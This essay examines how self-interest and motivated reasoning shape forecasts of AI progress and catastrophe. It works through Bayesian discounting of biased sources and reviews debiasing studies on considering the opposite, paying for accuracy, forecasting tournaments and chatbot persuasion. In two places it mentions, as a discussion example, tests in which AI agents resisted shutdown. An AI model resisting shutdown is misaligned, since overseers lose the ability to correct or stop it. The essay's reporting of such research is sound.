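Company leaders and safety researchers both benefit from forecasts of rapid AI progress, so their agreement on such forecasts is weaker evidence than agreement between people with opposite interests would be. But their interests mostly diverge on forecasts of catastrophe.

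The table also shows how easily people can find an interest that fits an error after the event. If a safety researcher's forecast was too high, a critic can say she wanted attention, and if it was too low, that she wanted to seem respectable. Accusers should have to say whether the interest would raise or lower the forecast before anyone knows the outcome.

People with a stake in a question can still be right about it. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it stands to lose business if machines can do the same work. After the Forecasting Research Institute published *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* in 2026, Good Judgment objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing the latest AI systems with human forecasts from a single exercise in 2024. Anyone can check that objection without considering Good Judgment's motives.

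### Looking for the effect of interests

*Introducing LEAP* compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, AI industry staff and policy specialists on the LEAP panel, two groups at a time, on every question about AI progress. Of the 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20, and a few more are unsurprising because the same people answered many questions. The result counts against the popular idea that AI staff expect fast progress because they profit from it. But only 20 of the 76 industry members worked for one of five leading AI companies, so the comparison could easily miss an effect confined to people with valuable shares.

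A more personal interest is the wish to live long enough to see the technology. Some people hope that very advanced AI will cure ageing, which would help them only if it arrived before they died. If that hope influences their forecasts, they should predict a date shortly before the end of their expected lives. A 30-year-old who expects to live another 50 years could predict AI in 45 years, while a 65-year-old who expects to live another 20 would have to predict it in 15.

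In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala used 95 dated predictions of human-level AI to test whether forecasters tend to choose dates just before their own deaths. They compared each date with the forecaster's life expectancy and found no sign of this pattern. More than a third of the predictions put human-level AI between 15 and 25 years ahead, and experts and non-experts were similar in this respect. Forecasters might have a different interest in choosing such a date, because it is near enough to make the subject exciting but far enough away that nobody will soon ask them to explain a failure. They may also just give such dates when they do not know.

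The wish to see human-level AI could still bias some individuals' forecasts, because the result is an average. It also combines people with opposite wishes, since someone who dreads AI would prefer it to arrive after her children's lifetimes. A commenter on Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, had long suspected that people predict human-level AI too early because they want to see it. The commenter then decided that social pressure had pushed one influential forecast towards dates that were too late, but conceded that this explanation was worryingly hard to test.

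Researchers who work on artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of what people can) expect it sooner than others do. In a survey that Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom ran in 2012 and 2013, people at conferences on the subject gave a median date of 2040 for a 50% chance of human-level AI, while highly cited AI researchers gave 2050. The research group AI Impacts took predictions like those Armstrong and Sotala had used, sorted them by the forecaster's profession, and found a difference in the same direction.

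Such a gap could come from motive, since these researchers' careers seem more important if the goal is close. It could also come from selection, because few people would devote a career to something they expected to be two centuries away. Or the researchers may know more. Recent progress has made the earlier dates look more plausible than they did at the time, which makes them weaker evidence of bias. The same three explanations apply to a safety researcher's fear and to an engineer's confidence.

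Researchers trying to separate motive from selection need to compare people who joined for similar reasons but ended up with different stakes. An AI company's value sometimes multiplies within months, so employees who received shares just before the rise may become rich while colleagues hired for the same jobs just after it do not. If the richer group then made more optimistic forecasts about safety, money would be a likely cause, provided the newcomers had not joined because of the company's sudden fame. For safety organisations, researchers could compare people who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, much as they could with applicants to MATS.

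## How far to discount a biased source, and what reduces the bias

Even if owning valuable shares makes an AI company's employees more confident that its systems are safe, the systems might still be safe. Philosophers call it the "genetic fallacy" to reject a belief as false because of how someone came to hold it. For example, a nervous man who always thinks he has left the stove on may sometimes be right.

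A finding of bias weakens testimony. Anyone who accepts an employee's word that a system is safe relies on his judgement, so it matters if his shares in the company make that judgement less reliable. The shares matter much less if he publishes a test that outsiders can repeat, because they can examine the test itself. The shares still matter a little, because he may have published only the tests that went well.

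This kind of selection can mislead people even when every witness is sincere. The philosopher Nathan Ballantyne (2015), in *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, points out that a lawyer looks for experts who will help her side, so a juror can discount their evidence without thinking that any of them is biased. Similarly, a company or campaign group that quotes five honest scientists may have chosen them because they support its position.

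### When it is reasonable to call someone biased

Ballantyne uses "debunking" to mean giving less weight to people's reports because one thinks they are biased. On his account, biased people tend to form inaccurate or unreasonable opinions on some question, though they may be right in a particular case. He examines four ways of arguing that an opponent is biased.

The crudest way to argue that an opponent is biased is to start by assuming that one's own opinion is right. The opponent must then be wrong, and since she is just as clever and well informed, bias must explain her mistake. Ballantyne rejects this argument because it would work against anyone who disagreed, including people who know more, and nobody who used it would ever have to change their mind.

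A better argument relies on evidence so strong that no reasonable person could reject it. Members of the Flat Earth Society have seen the photographs from space, so something other than lack of evidence must explain their belief. The same argument would apply to someone who still denied that AI can write working computer code. But nobody has evidence that strong about whether AI will cause a catastrophe.

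People can also point to a known source of bias. Suppose a man at a school music contest says that Aksel played better than Kirsten, and he turns out to be Aksel's father. We can reasonably discount his opinion, unless he is also a professional judge who has trained himself not to favor his own students. Ballantyne argues that a critic has to look for such corrective influences as well as biasing ones. A critic who mentions an engineer's shares in her company should also ask whether she has a record of reporting faults in its systems.

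The last argument is that one of us must be biased, and it isn't me. Ballantyne compares the person who says this to a pilot at high altitude. Lack of oxygen damages a pilot's reasoning without making it feel any different, so she needs an oxygen meter and can't restore her confidence in a fuel calculation by rechecking it. Likewise, people who know about the bias blind spot can't clear themselves of bias by rechecking their arguments and finding that they still look good.

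Ballantyne concludes that debunking our opponents is justified less often than we would like. He argues that we therefore lose a common excuse for ignoring them, and should hold many of our controversial opinions with less confidence. He also suggests that people might step aside from judgements they cannot make fairly, as journal editors and college deans do, though he is unsure how this would work for beliefs.

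His argument depends on how strong the blind spot is. If survey wording produces much of the effect, as Mandel and colleagues found some reason to think, people have less cause to distrust their judgments of their own bias. Kelly, whose book argues that opponents must often look biased to each other, maintains in *Bias defended* that an unbiased believer is generally better placed than a biased one to resist the pressure of disagreement. That may be true, but it doesn't help someone who can't tell whether she is biased.

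Joshi, in *Debunking Creedal Beliefs*, looks at the circumstances in which people hold a belief. An outsider can check these more easily than people's motives. He is suspicious of beliefs that other people scrutinise but that have almost no consequences for the individual if they are wrong. Most people's opinions about whether AI will destroy humanity fit this description, whichever opinion they hold. An engineer who must decide whether a system is ready to run a hospital's records is in a different position, because she will face consequences if she is wrong.

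### Motives that anyone can reverse

Each side in the AI dispute can easily accuse the other of self-interest. If a sceptic says that safety researchers exaggerate the danger to seem important, a worried person can reply that AI developers play it down for profit and admiration. The sceptic could also make the same charge against people who study nuclear war or climate change, so it cannot help anyone tell a real danger from an imaginary one.

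If a critic could have found a motive whatever an opponent had said, finding one is no evidence that the motive produced the opinion. Interests may still influence opinions, and one side's may be much stronger than the other's. To show that, a critic has to estimate how often a source would raise the alarm if the danger were real and how often it would do so if there were none.

### Calculating the discount

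Suppose Priya thinks a new AI system has a 20% chance of being dangerous, or odds of 1 to 4. A neutral institute would warn about 80% of dangerous systems and 20% of safe ones, so its warning has a likelihood ratio of 4 and raises her estimate to 50%.

A campaign group would warn about 90% of dangerous systems but also about 60% of safe ones, so its warning is 1.5 times as likely (90 ÷ 60) when a system is dangerous as when it is safe. Her odds that the system is dangerous become 1.5 to 4, and her estimate rises only to 27%. The table also includes a company that would rather reassure people.

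| Source | Warns if the system is dangerous | Warns if it is safe | Priya's estimate after a warning | Her estimate after the source calls it safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral institute | 80% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Campaign group | 90% | 60% | 27% | 6% |
| Company | 40% | 10% | 50% | 14% |

The campaign group's warning is worth less than the institute's but it is still worth something, so Priya would be wrong to ignore it.

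She may also only suspect that the group is biased, which justifies a smaller discount than proof would. If she thinks the group is equally likely to behave like the neutral institute or like the campaign group in the table, she can average their warning rates. She would then expect it to warn about 85% of dangerous systems and 40% of safe ones, which gives a ratio of about 2.1 and an estimate of 35%.

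The percentages should come from a source's record where there is one. If a group had warned about nine of ten products that turned out to be harmful and six of ten that turned out harmless, Priya could use those figures, though 20 products would give only a rough estimate. No source has a record on catastrophes caused by AI, so people who discount warnings about them have to guess the percentages, and they may choose ones that suit them.

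### Why statements against interest count for more

If the campaign group calls the system safe, Priya should lower her estimate to about 6%. The group says this of 40% of safe systems and only 10% of dangerous ones, which gives a likelihood ratio of 0.25. A reassurance from the neutral institute would have the same effect. Because the group is eager to warn, it often raises false alarms but rarely gives false reassurances. The company is eager to reassure, so its warning is as informative as one from the institute, but its reassurance lowers her estimate only to 14%.

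This works only if Priya understands the source's interests. Cynics say AI companies advertise their products by calling them dangerous. If they are right, a company might warn about, say, 40% of dangerous systems and 30% of safe ones. A warning would then be only 1.33 times as likely for a dangerous system as for a safe one, and would raise Priya's estimate only from 20% to 25%. She should give more weight to an admission that plainly hurts the company, such as one about a fault that delays a product, than to a general statement that AI could be dangerous.

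A source's interests can also change. A safety researcher who leaves the field and says the risks are exaggerated is speaking against his old interests, but he may have found a new audience that likes to hear it. The same is true of an executive who resigns from an AI company and becomes a well-known critic of it.

### Considering the opposite

Discounting protects a listener from someone else's bias, but reducing one's own bias is harder. Most of the Stanford students did not admit to the blind spot even after reading about it. Psychologists have had more success with exercises that give people a specific task.

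Lord and Lepper had shown with Ross that students judged studies of the death penalty by what the studies concluded. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested ways to reduce bias, with one experiment on how people take in new evidence about social issues and another on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. They told some participants to consider the opposite possibility and gave others materials that made it more obvious. Both methods reduced bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

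An instruction to be unbiased gives a stronger hint about what the researchers want than the other method does, so it should have worked better if participants had only been trying to please. It probably fails because people who already feel fair can't see what they should change. To use the other method on a study in which AI agents resisted shutdown, a reader can ask what she would have thought of the same study if the agents had complied.

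Lord and colleagues had only 150 participants across the two experiments, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. Mussweiler and Strack (2000), in *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect*, found that considering the opposite also reduces anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to drift towards a number they have just heard. Their participants included experts. An anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and considering the opposite compensates by bringing other facts to mind. Someone who has just heard a friend put the chance of an AI disaster at 30% could list reasons why the figure might be much too high or much too low.

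Considering the opposite can also backfire. Ballantyne cites a warning from the psychologist Norbert Schwarz and his colleagues that the harder people try to do it, the more they may convince themselves they were right. One likely reason is that people who struggle to think of a tenth objection take the struggle as a sign that few good ones exist. Looking for two strong objections may be safer than looking for a long list.

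### Paying for accurate answers

Kunda found that wanting to be accurate sometimes reduces bias, and money is a simple way to create that motive. Prior, Sood and Khanna (2015), in *You Cannot be Serious*, asked representative samples of Americans factual questions about the economy, including one about the unemployment rate, in 2004 and 2008. George W. Bush was president, so Republicans had a reason to understate economic problems and Democrats to overstate them.

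The researchers offered some people $1 for each correct answer in the first survey and $2 in the second. In 2008 they gave another group no money, but told them that the questions had right and wrong answers and that accuracy was really important. They measured bias as the percentage of answers that were wrong in a way that flattered the person's party, minus the percentage that were wrong in an unflattering way.

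| Survey | Bias with no incentive | Bias with payment | Bias with an appeal for accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 12.9 points | 8.1 points | Not tested |
| 2008 | 9.9 points | 3.8 points | 3.4 points |
| Both | 11.5 points | 6.1 points | – |

Payment removed almost half of the bias across the two surveys, and in 2008 a polite request worked about as well as paying $2 a question. These estimates are rough, since the combined reduction of 5.4 points has a margin of error of about 5 points either way and Prior and colleagues used one-tailed tests. Incentives seemed to help less when the questions named Bush, though that difference could have been due to chance.

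Payment may not have changed what anyone believed. Some people may have known the right answer all along but given the one that favored their party until doing so cost them a dollar. Others may not have known, and guessed in their party's favor because that was easiest. Payment gave them a reason to search their memories longer or guess more carefully. The incentives reduced bias among people who knew more about politics but made no difference among those who knew little, which suggests that many partisans could find a better answer when they wanted to.

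To separate ignorance from belief, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015), in *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, paid people a little for correct answers and also for saying "don't know". A Republican who takes the "don't know" payment instead of betting on the answer that makes Republicans look good is evidently not very sure of that answer. These payments sharply narrowed the gap between the parties.

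Both experiments show that surveys exaggerate how far partisans disagree about facts. They are weaker evidence that paying for accurate answers is a lasting remedy, because someone who answers accurately for two dollars may go back to giving answers that favor their party once the payment stops. If surveys on AI work in the same way, some of the gap between Democrats and Republicans on its dangers may also reflect party support rather than belief. Pollsters could check by paying for correct answers to factual questions, such as the number of reported accidents.

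### Forecasting tournaments

A forecasting tournament gives people a reason to be accurate for months instead of minutes, and it makes them state their predictions precisely. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) points out that a prediction that something "might happen" could mean a probability of 10% or 90%. Forecasters whose predictions fail can say that the event nearly happened or that it will happen later. People make both excuses in arguments about AI, and a question with a number and a date makes them harder to use.

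The psychologists Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes tested whether forecasting also makes people less partisan. In *Why good forecasters become better people*, the economics writer Tim Harford (2018) describes how they randomly assigned volunteers to either a forecasting tournament or a group that made no forecasts. One question was whether President Trump would announce within 100 days that the United States was leaving a trade agreement. At the end, the forecasters held more moderate opinions on a range of policies than the non-forecasters did, and they thought their political opponents were less extreme.

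Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018) reproduces the researchers' explanation that forecasting makes people aware of how little they know. Someone who believes that Trump will ruin trade, or that he will save American factories, has to turn that belief into probabilities and then compare them with what happens. This is similar to being asked to explain exactly how a policy works, which also tends to make people less sure of themselves.

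According to Good Judgment, the tournament lasted two years, and the less polarised participants were those who "actively engaged" in forecasting. If the comparison excluded dropouts, the remaining forecasters may have been more moderate from the start, despite the random assignment.

Moderate opinions are also not always more accurate. Superforecasters gave moderate forecasts of AI progress and were further off than most AI experts. A forecasting tournament can correct this over time by showing participants their mistakes, but only on questions whose answers will be known soon.

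Brief training may be more efficient than practice. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports on forecasting tournaments that American intelligence agencies sponsored over four years. Some forecasters received less than an hour of training in how to avoid common errors, and their Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than those of a control group. The Brier score measures accuracy by averaging the squared differences between the probabilities people gave and what happened. However, the forecasters' errors may have had little to do with what they wanted to be true.

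### Stating the other side's case

Many people recommend stating an opponent's position so well that the opponent would accept the summary. This is a good test of understanding, and it may also reduce bias. People assigned at random to argue for a position tend to shift their beliefs towards it, so arguing the other side's case might counteract an existing motive. But someone who argued only that case could replace one bias with another.

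The recommendation combines two exercises that may have different effects. Gamba (2025) argues that analytical exercises can neglect the empathy needed to reduce hostility, whereas imagining another person's perspective creates compassion that often fades without changing opinions. Gamba's experiment therefore independently varies whether people write or debate their arguments and whose perspective they take. Experiments like this are needed because an ordinary debate changes both at once.

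The most thorough trial of a way to reduce bias about AI risk was a 2023 project in which sceptics and worried people summarised each other's views on video calls. They hardly changed their forecasts. That is discouraging, but nobody measured how biased the participants were before or after. If they still disagreed because of honest differences in their priors, there was no bias for the exercise to correct.

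Opponents seem to do better when they design a test together. In *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (2026), Mellers, Yuan and colleagues worked with two camps of psychologists who disagreed about why people overestimate how many minority faces they see in a display. Language models extracted each camp's claims, identified where they conflicted and drafted experiments, which the psychologists improved. After the two camps saw the results, their confidence in the main hypotheses converged.

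The researchers did not compare this with a collaboration without AI, so the models may have added little. Two experiments could answer much of the question in that collaboration, which is probably the more important difference from the dispute over AI risk. Sceptics and worried people could use the same procedure on smaller questions, such as whether an AI agent that resists shutdown in a test does so because it misunderstood its instructions.

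### Conversations with AI systems

In 2024 Costello and colleagues used conversations with an AI system to reduce people's belief in conspiracy theories. An AI system can reply to the particular reasons a person gives and produce more relevant facts than most human opponents could remember. Later experiments found that such systems can also persuade people of falsehoods, so being persuaded by one does not prove that a person has become less biased.

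It also matters whose side people think the system is on. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans each discuss with ChatGPT an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Over three exchanges, ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the economists' view. Some participants first read that ChatGPT had learned mainly from sources that favored the other party. The strongest version of this warning added a picture of OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party.

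People's agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4 without a warning and by 0.86 points with the strongest warning, so that warning cut persuasion by 28%, give or take 12 percentage points. Without a warning, 34.4% of people gave up the belief entirely or switched to the economists' view, compared with 22.1% of those who read the strongest one. People who read that warning also wrote more and argued back more, but they did not become noticeably more dismissive.

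DiGiuseppe and Robison think this looks like motivated reasoning. But Priya also discounted a source she thought was biased, and she had no motive. Participants could not check most of what ChatGPT told them in three exchanges. Since they had to take some of it on trust, it makes sense that they would question a suspect source more closely.

The warning reduced persuasion even when a person's mistaken belief was one that the other party usually holds, which favors the less charitable interpretation. For example, suppose a Republican who supports rent control has read that ChatGPT favors Democrats. If ChatGPT then argues against rent control, she should find it more convincing than usual, because the argument goes against its supposed bias. Perhaps participants did not work this out, or did not know which party favors rent control. Either way, they seem to have reacted more to the warning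 itself than to what it implied about the argument.

In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans discuss a political issue of their choice with a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one of the parties and either agreed or disagreed with them. The researchers then measured how much more warmly people felt towards their own party than towards the other. Before the conversations, this gap averaged 47.5 points.

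Compared with people whose chatbot was an agreeable member of their own party, those whose chatbot was an agreeable opponent had a 5.3-point smaller gap between their warmth towards their own party and towards the other, mostly because they felt warmer towards the other party. The gap was 3.1 points smaller for those whose chatbot belonged to their own party but disagreed with them, mostly because they felt colder towards their own party. Both groups also thought the parties were less divided on the issue.

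None of the conversations noticeably changed people's own opinions. When 1,627 of the participants answered the questions again at least four weeks later, almost all the effects had disappeared. People had also found the surprising conversations less satisfying, so they might not choose to have them. The method may help opponents quarrel less for a while, but there is no sign that it makes anyone handle evidence more fairly.

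### Which remedies people have tried on technology risks

Researchers have tried structured argument and forecasting on AI itself. Neither the 2022 tournament nor the LEAP panel included a comparison group that made no forecasts, so they cannot show whether forecasting made anyone less biased about AI.

DiGiuseppe and Robison cite work in which AI systems moved people closer to expert opinion on climate change. The same method would be harder to use on the dangers of AI, because there is no expert consensus for a chatbot to explain and the company that built the chatbot has a stake in the answer. Asking systems from several companies to argue both sides could help somewhat, though all of those companies sell AI.

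The experiments on payment and on considering the opposite dealt with economics, social issues and personality. The tables that Hemesath and Tepe showed to Germans would be a good way to extend them to AI, because each table has a correct answer and people's attitudes to AI are known to affect how they read it. Researchers could randomly offer some people money, ask others to imagine the opposite result, and tell the rest only to be fair. A month later, they could show everyone new tables, with no money or instructions, to see whether any improvement had lasted.
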